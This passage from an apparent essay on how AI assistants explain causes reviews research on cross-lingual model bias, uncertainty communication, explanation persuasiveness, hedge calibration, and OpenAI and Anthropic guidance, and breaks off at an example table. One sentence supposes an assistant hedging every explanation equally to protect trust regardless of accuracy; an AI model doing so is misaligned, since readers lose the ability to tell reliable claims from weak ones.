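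In a smaller experiment, *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested whether 13 models responded consistently to 14 disputed statements in Romanian, English, Hungarian and Russian. The models answered yes or no, then rated their agreement from 1 to 10, then wrote an essay. Over four identical runs, they gave the same yes-or-no answer every time in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. A model's rating often contradicted its yes-or-no answer.

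Language also changed the answers. Where the historical consensus was strong, as on the Romanian government's responsibility for crimes during the Holocaust, answers in the four languages nearly always agreed. On whether Romanians were the majority in Transylvania in 1918, the Hungarian answers scored only 0.38 for agreement with the consensus across all models and languages, where 1 is full agreement. The Russian answers scored 0.15 on whether the communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

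Some of this instability comes from the questions. The statements mix the kinds of disagreement that historians have about 1914, and the researchers told the models not to reply "it depends". The population of Transylvania is a matter of fact, so an answer that changes with the language is clearly a failure. Whether the Treaty of Trianon, which confirmed Hungary's loss of Transylvania, was a "historical injustice" is a moral question. Whether Michael the Brave, a prince who briefly united three Romanian lands in 1600, acted from a national goal is a question about his motives, and the evidence for those may be thin. A model forced to answer yes or no to the last two questions might well give inconsistent answers.

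Cocu and colleagues consulted a professional medievalist on the wording. They state few limits, mainly that they assumed general-purpose models could score historical statements and write detailed answers. They say later work should compare models of different sizes and training. They also found that the most consistent models were not always judged the most accurate or neutral, so a model that gives the same account of a war every time may be repeating the same mistake.

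## How readers respond to hedged and competing explanations

An assistant that weighs the evidence honestly will often have to say that a cause is uncertain or that historians disagree about it. The many experiments on how readers react to such statements measure different things. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' answers, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what someone does with the advice. Neither is the same as an accurate belief. A reader may trust an assistant more after seeing a *hedge*, a weakening phrase such as "probably" or "may have", without getting any nearer to the right answer.

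Most of this research comes from science communication. Participants typically read a claim about a vaccine or the climate, not an explanation of a war or a market fall, so the results apply only by analogy to questions about why an event happened.

### Four types of uncertainty

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications containing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Each experiment compared a message that mentioned uncertainty with one that did not. The review sorts the messages into four types, which the last column here applies to explanations of events.

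| Type | What the message admits | Example about an event |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient | A known gap in knowledge | Historians have not seen the records of Putin's decision |
| Technical | Limits of measurement or modelling, given as a range or probability | There is a 40% to 80% chance that Russia would still have invaded |
| Consensus | Disagreement among experts or within the evidence | Historians disagree about how much the blank cheque mattered |
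| Scientific | Future research may overturn any finding | New documents could change this account |

Consensus uncertainty, which means showing experts in disagreement, caused most of the harm to credibility and belief. It never made a message more convincing or its source more credible. Deficient uncertainty sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and few researchers had tested scientific uncertainty.

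For technical uncertainty, Gustafson and Rice report only positive effects or none, though their table includes a partial exception. In experiments on chemical hazards, giving a range made people trust the source more but think it less expert. An assistant that gives a range could likewise seem honest but a little less competent.

The review counts how many experiments found a statistically significant effect but does not average the effect sizes, which is a weakness when interpreting these null results. Many of the experiments were small, and a small experiment will usually miss a small effect, so the null results could hide a slight but consistent harm.

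### How large the effects are

Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, averaged effect sizes from 43 articles. They merged deficient and scientific uncertainty into one type. They report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small.

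| What the message admits | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge | +0.09 (13 results) | −0.05 (6 results), could be chance |
| Disagreement | −0.08 (12 results), could be chance | −0.12 (10 results) |
| Limits of measurement, including ranges | −0.06 (23 results), could be chance | −0.15 (3 results) |

These effects are tiny. At +0.09, the average person who read about a gap in knowledge gave the message or its source a higher credibility rating than about 54% of those who read a version that didn't mention the gap. None of the three types had a detectable effect on what people intended to do.

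The −0.12 for disagreement is an effect on attitudes, meaning how favourably people viewed the message's subject. The effect on credibility was smaller and could be chance, so the average gives weaker support than the earlier review for the idea that disagreement makes a source less credible.

The −0.15 for limits of measurement seems to contradict Gustafson and Rice, who found no harm from technical uncertainty. Separating the outcomes removes part of the conflict, because the −0.15 also concerns attitudes. That figure rests on only three results. The two reviews also classify vague remarks differently. Guo and colleagues count a remark such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as a limit of measurement, while Gustafson and Rice put such remarks under deficient uncertainty and keep the technical type for numbers.

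Direct comparisons suggest that it matters whether uncertainty is expressed in words or as a numerical range. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* pools four experiments that tested both formats. Mentioning uncertainty in any form lowered trust in the figures by *d* = 0.34, while a numerical range lowered it by only 0.15. Words also made the figures seem about twice as uncertain as ranges did.

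Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a range. The range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but didn't change trust in the source. According to Scimex's press summary, *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, a vague remark that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in the source.

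Some loss of trust in an uncertain number is good, because it shows that readers have understood the uncertainty. It is harmful if they also think less of the source for being honest about it. Readers can judge from a range how much to doubt a figure, but they can't judge this from a statement that "it could be higher or lower." However, an assistant's probability that a factor contributed to a war is less well defined than a count of infections, and readers may not respond to a range around it in the same way.

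In the most recent review to average the research, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of the 28 studies, 23 had individually found no effect. The result was the same among the seven studies with no major design flaws. There is therefore little evidence that admitting doubt either destroys or builds trust.

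Most of those studies used invented sources. Someone who reads one statement from a fictitious health authority has no past experience with it, whereas a person may ask the same assistant questions every day and gradually learn how often its hedged claims turn out to be right.

The same hedge may also reduce an assistant's credibility more in some countries than in others. Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty lowered credibility by 0.15 in countries where people tend to find uncertainty threatening, such as Japan and South Korea, and made no difference elsewhere. But most of the samples from the first group of countries came from a single study, so this evidence is only tentative.

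### When experts disagree

Two experts leave a reader uncertain about the facts when they disagree, or when they agree on a wide range. *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025) compared these cases. In the first experiment, 100 British and American adults imagined four decisions, such as whether to buy a new medicine. Some read that two bloggers both put the medicine's success rate at 30% to 70%, while others read that one put it at 30% and the other at 70%.

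The bloggers who disagreed with each other seemed less credible, and their readers had weaker preferences about what to do. Zhu and colleagues think readers assume there is only one truth, conclude that at least one blogger must be wrong, and then suspect incompetence or bias. When the researchers counteracted the loss of credibility in a later experiment, disagreement weakened people's preferences less.

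*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a similar result. Experts were seen as less credible when half of them said that studies linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when they all agreed that the link was uncertain.

The reader's inference is sound for success rates, since a medicine can't work for both 30% and 70% of the same patients. But it is often wrong for history, because historians who seem to disagree may be answering different questions, as some who write about 1914 are. Saying "historians disagree" can therefore mislead readers unless they also learn what the disagreement is about.

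These experiments do not show whether the historians, the assistant or both lose credibility when an assistant reports a dispute among historians. The closest evidence is about journalism and is mixed. In one experiment described in the same review, readers trusted both journalists and scientists more when a news story attributed more uncertainty to the scientists who had done the research. In another, trust in the medical profession rose when outside researchers raised the doubts, but not when the original scientists did.

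### When the explanation changes later

The first explanation of a sudden event is often wrong, as the early claims about the Iberian blackout were. An assistant may have to give the same person a different explanation a week later.

In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this sequence with 800 people online. Participants read a fictional health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version expressed no uncertainty, one expressed uncertainty without giving a reason, and two gave reasons for it, such as incomplete patient records. Everyone then learned that new data did show a link. People who had read about the uncertainty lost less trust in the authority than those who had not, and giving a reason did no apparent harm.

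*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports a similar finding by Batteux and colleagues. When a vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had announced, trust fell less among people whose first message had conveyed uncertainty. The result is more believable because the two experiments agree, although both involve vaccines and a single correction. In an Undark interview, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries calls her own experiment "very artificial" and accepts that its participants were mostly young, educated and used to the internet.

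Hedging can protect trust in a source when its explanation fails, but that trust helps people only if the source deserves it. An assistant could exploit this protection by hedging every explanation equally. It would rarely lose trust when one failed, but readers couldn't use its hedges to tell which explanations were more reliable. Dries told Undark that communicators should aim to be trustworthy, which is separate from winning trust.

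### When the evidence contradicts the reader

Communicating uncertainty can have an average effect of zero either because it affects no one or because it moves people in opposite directions. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) reports the second pattern in two experiments in the United States.

In the first experiment, 601 people rated how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. They then read a message saying either that the vaccines were linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, or that they were not. Half the messages also explained why the evidence was uncertain. The second experiment, with 1,001 people, used the same design to test beliefs about extreme weather, with messages about hurricane evidence.

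When a message expressed no uncertainty, readers trusted it more the better it fitted what they already believed. In the hurricane experiment, trust rose by about half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of better fit, but by only about a tenth of a standard deviation when the message included uncertainty. Readers who disliked the finding trusted the uncertain version more than the plain one, while those who liked it trusted the uncertain version less. As a result, average trust in the information was almost the same for both versions.

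The reversal appeared both when the message reported more hurricanes and when it reported no increase, so it isn't limited to one political side. In the vaccine experiment, it appeared only when the message denied a link. The researchers suspect this is because too few people with strong views read the other version.

People's trust in a message did not match its effect on their beliefs. Supporters of vaccines who read that there was no link, but that the evidence was uncertain, trusted this message less than the plain denial, yet became more inclined to believe there was a link. Sceptics trusted the uncertain denial more, but it changed their beliefs no more than the plain one did.

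Similarly, a person convinced that NATO enlargement caused the invasion of Ukraine may find a hedged case for the colonial explanation more trustworthy than a confident one, without finding the explanation any more likely to be true. This is a guess based on two experiments about science, neither of which asked people to choose between causes.

Reporting disagreement may divide readers more than admitting gaps in the evidence. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Nan and Daily in which people read that scientists disagreed about the safety of vaccines. Supporters of vaccines became more favourable and opponents less so, perhaps because each group could side with the scientists it already agreed with. Dries and colleagues found no such polarisation when messages gave one finding and a reason to doubt it. Rival explanations of a war are closer to Nan and Daily's message, since they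 also give each reader a side to take.

### Why a causal story persuades

A confident single account has an advantage over a hedged one even before anyone checks the evidence, because explaining a claim makes people more likely to believe it. Tešić and Hahn (2023) studied this in five experiments in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*. They give the example of a scientist who says that cows produce more milk when they listen to classical music. The scientist can stop there or explain that the music relaxes the cows and relaxed cows produce more.

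Adding an explanation made people more confident in the claim, partly because it made the speaker seem more reliable. They took the explanation as a sign that the speaker knew the subject.

When a person explains the mechanism behind a claim, it is often sensible to find the claim more believable, since someone who knows nothing about cattle, for example, would struggle to describe a mechanism involving them. But a language model can produce a fluent mechanism for almost any claim, true or false, so the mechanism alone should hardly change the reader's mind.

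In the last experiment, causal explanations raised confidence most when the explainer was unreliable. This may be because a reliable speaker has already convinced people, so an explanation adds less.

Earlier work that Tešić and Hahn review shows how easily this happens. In a study by Anderson and colleagues, people asked to explain why risk-takers make better firefighters then estimated a stronger relationship between risk-taking and firefighting ability than people who had explained nothing. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors were more confident in a verdict when the evidence formed a better story. The philosopher J. D. Trout has pointed out that an explanation can make people feel they understand something better without improving their understanding.

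The jury research comes closest to the question of why an event happened, because jurors often have to decide who caused a particular death. In the other experiments, participants mostly judge whether a claim is true, whereas someone who asks why the market fell already knows that it fell and is unsure only about the cause. A good story probably makes readers more confident in the cause it proposes too, but these experiments do not show how much, or whether presenting a rival story beside it would cancel the effect.

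People also tend to judge a simple explanation more probable than a complicated one. Simplicity is a poor guide when the complicated explanation involves common causes. Suppose a machine could have been stopped by one rare fault with a 1% chance, or by two ordinary faults occurring together, each with an independent 20% chance. The chance of both ordinary faults is 4%, so the explanation with two causes starts out four times as likely as the simpler one. The more complicated explanation is often the more likely one for complex events. For example, a chain of failures caused the Iberian blackout, although "too much solar power" is easier to grasp.

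Readers may give less weight to simplicity when they can see that explanations conflict, because they can then also compare the sources. Harsch and Kendeou (2025) examined this possibility in *The contributions of explanation simplicity and source expertise*, using three experiments in which participants read pairs of conflicting scientific explanations that varied in simplicity and source expertise. The published abstract does not include which explanations readers preferred, so we cannot tell from it how far expertise offsets simplicity.

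### Uncertain answers from language models

Experiments with language models mostly use factual questions whose answers researchers can check, so they can measure whether people end up with the right answer, which science communication studies usually leave out. The "explanations" in these experiments are usually supporting details for a fact, such as a list of the years in which Paris hosted the Olympics, and rarely accounts of why an event happened.

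According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model's wrong answers, and that the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The first phrase may no longer have that effect, because people have had two more years to get used to chatbots' hedges.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment by some of the same researchers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with right or wrong answers from a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether each answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

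Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which shows that some of them were reading it closely. People given an explanation or links were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

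This is some of the clearest evidence that an explanation can persuade readers without being accurate. An explanation that makes readers more likely to accept any answer does not help them tell good answers from bad. Kim and colleagues also note that people favour longer and more detailed explanations, and a language model can very easily produce detail about a war's origins.

Links to sources may help readers less when the question is why something happened. A reader can follow a link to check how often Paris hosted the Olympics, but a news article saying that markets fell because of tariffs confirms only that a journalist made the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* says that citations can raise trust even when they support an answer poorly.

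*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested whether a model's wording can convey its confidence to readers. The researchers selected each explanation's wording to match the model's confidence. With these explanations, readers' confidence matched the accuracy of the answers more closely than it did with the models' usual explanations, and it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This held for all three models, although readers' confidence was generally still less well calibrated than the models' own. Hedges can therefore improve a reader's judgement if they vary with the model's real chance of being right, but nobody can check this answer by answer when the question is what caused a war.

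An answer can also indicate uncertainty at different levels of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues gave eight hard medical questions to each of 192 American graduates who did not work in medicine. A model had answered four of the questions correctly and four wrongly. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and a second saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the argument with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the model's less certain words shaded red.

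Shading individual words to show uncertainty raised people's agreement with the model to 73% of questions, compared with 67% when they saw no uncertainty display. The other two displays had little effect on agreement but made people less confident in their own answers.

People who saw the diagram of steps searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and clicked the model's links less often. The click rates in the paper are not all consistent, so the direction of the difference in clicks is more reliable than its size. One participant who saw the diagram felt no need to verify because the tool had summarised all the key information.

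People shown the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the model had got wrong and only 16% of those it had got right. In the group shown no uncertainty, search rates did not differ detectably between the two. Even so, between 62% and 66% of final answers were correct in all four groups, and the differences could be due to chance.

The experiment can't show whether detail itself caused these changes, because each group saw a different kind of display and each kind of score was calculated differently. The scores came from a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and may have been overconfident. If so, they would have helped people avoid mistakes less than accurate scores would.

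An explanation of a war is a chain of steps, so an assistant that states its confidence in each step is giving something similar to the third display. This risks making readers feel that the answer has already been checked, as Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions did.

Outside the laboratory, users see hedges, links and explanations together. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that records of real conversations show what users type next but rarely what they believe or later decide. A user who is given two rival explanations of a war and replies "thanks" may have accepted both, picked one or stopped reading.

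## Writing the answer

An assistant should choose which kind of answer to give based mainly on the evidence about the cause. It can't rely on readers' reactions, because a hedged explanation may keep their trust and still be wrong.

### What each kind of answer is good for

When one explanation is far better supported than the others, the assistant should simply give it. The Titanic sank because it hit an iceberg, and someone who asks why it sank would learn less from a list of theories. A single account is also easy to remember and act on, and it can be proved wrong, unlike "it could be several things." If a mechanic blames the battery, the car's owner knows what to buy, and if a new battery doesn't help, he knows the mechanic was wrong.

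When a single account fails, it is usually because the model has invented a story. Even on a dull trading day, a search will turn up a headline, and a language model can make up a mechanism that connects it to the fall in prices. Readers can't tell from the finished paragraph which part came from a source and which part the model made up. One check is to ask whether the same story would have worked if prices had risen. For example, "Investors weighed the chances of an interest-rate cut" fits a rise as well as a fall, so it doesn't explain why prices fell.

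An assistant should present rival explanations when the evidence supports more than one. Readers may know something the assistant does not, or start from different assumptions, and they can use this to weigh the alternatives only if the answer includes them. An assistant that backs the wrong explanation may also repeat it to millions of people, far more than a historian would mislead with one book. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, raises this concern and warns against "a homogenization of views".

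The usual failure is *false balance*, giving explanations equal standing when the evidence for them is unequal. An assistant can describe each side accurately and still mislead by giving both the same space and ending with "ultimately, it depends whom you ask". Ortu and colleagues found a good deal of this in their tests on contested history. A less familiar version presents causes that worked together as competing explanations. If an assistant describes the Iberian blackout as a dispute between "bad planning" and "faults at power plants", a reader may accept one true cause and reject another. An assistant trying to avoid false balance can also drop a minority view that has real evidence behind it.

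When nobody has established a cause, it is best for the assistant to say that the cause is not known. In the first hours after a train crash, any cause the assistant names has a good chance of being wrong, and a reader who never sees the correction will go on believing it. A wrong answer can also hurt somebody, for example by wrongly blaming a signaller.

Admitting doubt can lead to an empty answer. "The war resulted from a complex mix of political, economic and social factors" is true of nearly every war, so it doesn't explain why a particular one happened. Even when the cause is unknown, an assistant usually knows what happened and in what order, which explanations the evidence has ruled out, and who is investigating. Omitting all this makes the answer much less useful without making it more honest.

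### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. OpenAI rejects an answer that flatly states one reason, and another that calls everything speculation because Acme never gave a reason. The approved answer gives the reason that reports suggest, adds another possible one, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything.

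This is a good pattern, but it leaves out which reason is better supported. It also implies that official confirmation would settle the matter. A company that buys another to get rid of a competitor is unlikely to announce that motive, so its official reason would be weak evidence.

OpenAI asks models to express uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also asks models to use everyday phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. OpenAI lists historical counterfactuals among the questions that may have no definitive answer.

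On contested topics, OpenAI wants an assistant to present the strongest arguments for each position, with attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". It forbids evasion, as well as false neutrality where there is no valid opposing view. In one of its examples of a violation, the assistant answers a question about Tiananmen Square with the site's general history and omits the killings of 1989.

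OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an 18 August 2026 update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both are relevant when someone asks why the market "crashed" on a day when it barely moved.

Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to base that confidence on the evidence, even where the evidence conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". It also counts selective emphasis that creates a false impression as deception, and false balance would often be an example. On political subjects, Anthropic wants Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

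Anthropic gives an example that is close to a why-question. Someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't necessarily claim that nothing could have been done, but could point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time. This answer is honest about the cause without blaming the owner.

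These rules exclude the worst answers but leave several decisions open. OpenAI's two standards, acceptance and evidence, can conflict, for instance when newly opened archives support an explanation that few historians accept yet. The assistant should then follow the evidence and mention that most specialists still disagree.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Why prices rose under a particular president is both a political and a factual question. If economists find strong evidence for one cause and little for another, equal depth can produce false balance. The most sensible reading is that Claude should examine each explanation with equal care and then report how well the evidence supports each one, but Anthropic's principle does not specify how much space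 each should get.

Neither company says how to grade an answer that names one real cause of a war and omits two others. OpenAI's ranking treats answers as either right or wrong, but most explanations of complex events are partly right.

### Choosing between them

OpenAI's ranking becomes more useful with numbers attached. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −2. If *p* is the chance that the leading explanation is right, the expected values are:

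Confident answer: *p* − 2(1 − *p*)

Hedged answer: 0.7*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*)

The confident answer is worth more than the hedged one when *p* is above 83%, and the hedged answer is better than no answer when *p* is above 42%. Suppose the user is about to sell their pension fund because of the explanation. A confident wrong answer might then be worth −10 and a hedged wrong one −2, which raises the thresholds to 96% and 74%. The values are invented, but they show why no single threshold suits every user.

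The sum also leaves out the option of giving more than one explanation. An assistant that puts one explanation at 50% and another at 35% can give both, instead of backing the first or staying silent. The following rule includes that option. Its percentages are judgements for ordinary questions with little at stake, and they apply to mutually exclusive explanations.

| State of the evidence | Answer |
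|---|---|
| One explanation is above about 90%, and specialists do not seriously dispute it | A single account, with hedges only on weaker details |
| One explanation is between about 40% and 90%, and no other comes close | The leading explanation with a hedge, and a sentence on the main alternative |
| Two or more explanations have substantial support | Rival explanations, best supported first, with the evidence that separates them |
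| No explanation reaches about 40% and none has substantial support, or "something else" leads | Explicit uncertainty, with what is known and what the evidence has ruled out |

When experts disagree, the assistant should find out what they disagree about before changing its answer. If they dispute the facts, it should present the rival explanations. If they agree on what happened but argue over who deserves the blame, it can give a single account of the events and describe the argument about blame in a separate sentence. When an event is new, a lack of disagreement may only mean that no specialist has studied it yet.

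The assistant should give the same probabilities whatever the user plans to do with the answer. But a user deciding whether to sell shares or accuse a colleague needs to hear more about how the explanation could be wrong than someone who is just curious.

Early evidence about an event tends to look stronger than it is. News sites copy one another in the first hours, and the true cause may be one that nobody has suggested yet, as happened with the Iberian blackout. An assistant should therefore assign a large probability to "something else" at first and lower it as investigators publish measurements.

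If a user wants only one sentence, the assistant should still express its doubt, as in "It was probably fear of competition from AI, though a fall this small may have no single cause."

### Confidence in each claim

Most good answers combine claims that the assistant holds with different degrees of confidence. An assistant may know that a company's shares fell 13%, be nearly certain what set off the fall, and have little idea why the whole market fell on the same day. A single statement of confidence for the whole answer would be wrong for at least one of these claims.

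As with the steps of a counterfactual, the doubts compound. Five independent claims that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all being true. If the assistant says it is 59% confident in its answer, every claim looks doubtful, but if it says 90%, the reader won't expect a mistake, although there is a 41% chance of at least one.

OpenAI allows a qualifier either near the uncertain part or at the end of the answer. Putting it near the uncertain part is usually better, because a closing line such as "this analysis may contain errors" doesn't help the reader find them. The assistant also shouldn't hedge what it knows, because that makes it harder for the reader to tell which claims are actually uncertain.

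Confidence normally falls as causal claims get stronger. Showing that something was the main cause of an event is harder than showing that it contributed, and saying how much difference it made is harder still. Readers can confuse these claims. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, recall the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top group of carcinogens. The group reflects whether something can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk, and the announcement didn't make that clear. Readers may similarly take "Tariffs almost certainly contributed" to mean that tariffs had a large effect, unless the assistant adds that the effect may have been small.

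An assistant should also choose its connecting words carefully. Financial reporters often write that shares fell "as", "amid" or "on" some piece of news, which suggests that the news caused the fall without quite saying so. An assistant that copies this wording makes the same vague suggestion. It could instead say that shares fell after the news, and how likely it is that the news caused the fall.

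"May have" is true of almost anything, so "probably" or "there is a small chance that" is nearly always better. "The cause is unclear" could mean that the assistant's search found nothing, that investigators have not finished, or that the records no longer exist. The assistant should say which it means, because the user should look elsewhere in the first case, wait in the second, and stop waiting in the third.

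### Words for probabilities

The American intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, have each defined what their probability words mean. The agencies' definitions are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets their standards for analysis. The IPCC has its own scale for its reports.

| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
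|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | | 99–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | |
| Extremely likely | | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | | above 50% |
| Roughly even chance (ICD 203); about as likely as not (IPCC) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | | 0–5% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | |
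| Exceptionally unlikely | | 0–1% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. American intelligence analysts call an 85% chance "very likely" and a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists using the IPCC's scale call them "likely" and "more likely than not". The analysts' ranges meet end to end, so nearly every probability has one term, but the IPCC's ranges overlap. A 97% chance is therefore "extremely likely", "very likely" and "likely" all at once on the IPCC's scale, and a reader who sees "likely" can't be sure whether it means 70% or 97%.

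Both institutions separate the likelihood of a claim from confidence in the judgement. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% chance that a minister resigned because of a scandal may be little more than a guess. The IPCC rates its confidence from very low to very high, based on how good and how consistent the evidence is. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. An assistant can avoid the jargon by saying "probably, but only one report supports this".

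The ICD 203 scale suits an assistant better because its ranges don't overlap and its use of "likely" is closer to ordinary speech. But chatbot users have not seen the table. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people vary widely in how they read the same probability word, and that those less comfortable with numbers often misread percentages. Giving both a word and a percentage, as in "very likely (about 85%)", helps make up for the weaknesses of each.

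Giving a percentage departs from OpenAI's default of leaving them out. That default makes sense for a casual question about Paraguay's population. For a disputed cause, the reader experiments suggest that a number or range reduces trust less than a vague remark does, so one percentage on the main claim seems worth including. It should be a round number, because even "about 85%" is more exact than most judgements about a market can justify, and "83%" would imply a measurement nobody made. Where the estimate is rougher still, the assistant should give a range.

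### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

A scale helps only if the model applies it, and two 2026 studies suggest that models don't do this reliably.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses hedges with its own meanings. For example, it might write "perhaps" when it is nearly certain, which would still be informative if it always did so. They tested 13 models on 11 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and measured how often the new answers contradicted the sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged these estimates over every sentence in which the model had used it.

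Within one dataset, a model's average confidence when it used a given hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge fairly well, with typical errors of 8 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the errors grew to between 12 and 29 points, and GPT-5's rose from 11 to 26. So a reader who learned what a model's "probably" means on one subject couldn't rely on that meaning on another.

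Different hedges also meant nearly the same thing. In Gemini-3.1-Pro, the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidence was only 8% of the mean, although confidence in individual sentences generally ran from 0 to 100%. Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had included in the ranking as a category. Without that category, the average rank correlation between datasets, where 1 means an identical order, fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. It did not fall for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

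In these models, then, the difference between "probably" and "possibly" carried little information. The larger models showed several distinct levels of confidence, but the levels were close together. The method measures only whether a model repeats itself, so a mistake it repeats every time would count as confidence.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues removed the problem of self-knowledge by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models another system's forecasts of events such as a flood or a cancer diagnosis, each a set of 100 numbers. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", to describe how likely the event was, and one of another seven to describe how certain the forecast was. The researchers used 100 different forecasts and repeated each one ten times in every setting.

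The models generally chose the same phrase when given the same numbers again, but they didn't consistently choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities. The score counted how often a model gave a stronger phrase to a lower number and penalised models that never used some of the phrases. The models did much worse with the certainty of the forecast than with the likelihood of the event. Changing only the subject of the forecast could change the results.

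The researchers then gave the models the key figures, so the models no longer had to work them out from the samples. This made the models less sensitive to the subject, but the mismatch between numbers and words remained, so the problem is at least partly in how the models choose the word. Six of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

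In earlier work that Cerda-Mardini and colleagues review, Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. This is worrying because people who ask about wars and market crashes are often anxious, and they are the ones who most need to know how certain the explanation is.

An assistant should therefore choose a probability before it writes, then take the word for it from a fixed table. Developers could put this table in the model's instructions, or use ordinary software to check each word against its number. Printing the number beside the word also lets readers notice when the two don't match.

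### Dating the answer

An explanation of a recent event can go out of date within hours, and the user may reread or forward it days later. The assistant should give the date of its latest evidence, which can be much earlier than the date of the conversation. "As of the investigators' statement of 9 May" is more useful than "as of today" if nothing has come out since.

The assistant should also say what future evidence could change its answer and which way each result would point. For example, "If the flight recorder shows that both engines kept running, fuel contamination becomes unlikely." This is more useful than "More information may emerge," which is always true, because the reader can update the explanation without asking again. The assistant can also use this to test its explanation, which probably has little content if no possible evidence could change it.

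A claim that a cause is unknown can also go out of date, so an assistant should search before making one. A model whose training data ended in the summer of 2025 would have learned that nobody knew the full cause of the Iberian blackout, and could repeat this long after the expert panel reported in March 2026.

If the explanation changes, the assistant should state the old claim, the new one and the evidence for the change. Otherwise, the user can't tell whether the facts changed or the assistant just produced a different answer.

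### Three answers, good and bad

The evidence for the events in the examples below appears earlier. In the first example, someone asks on the evening of 23 February 2026 why the American stock market fell.

| Poor answer | Better answer |
|---|---|
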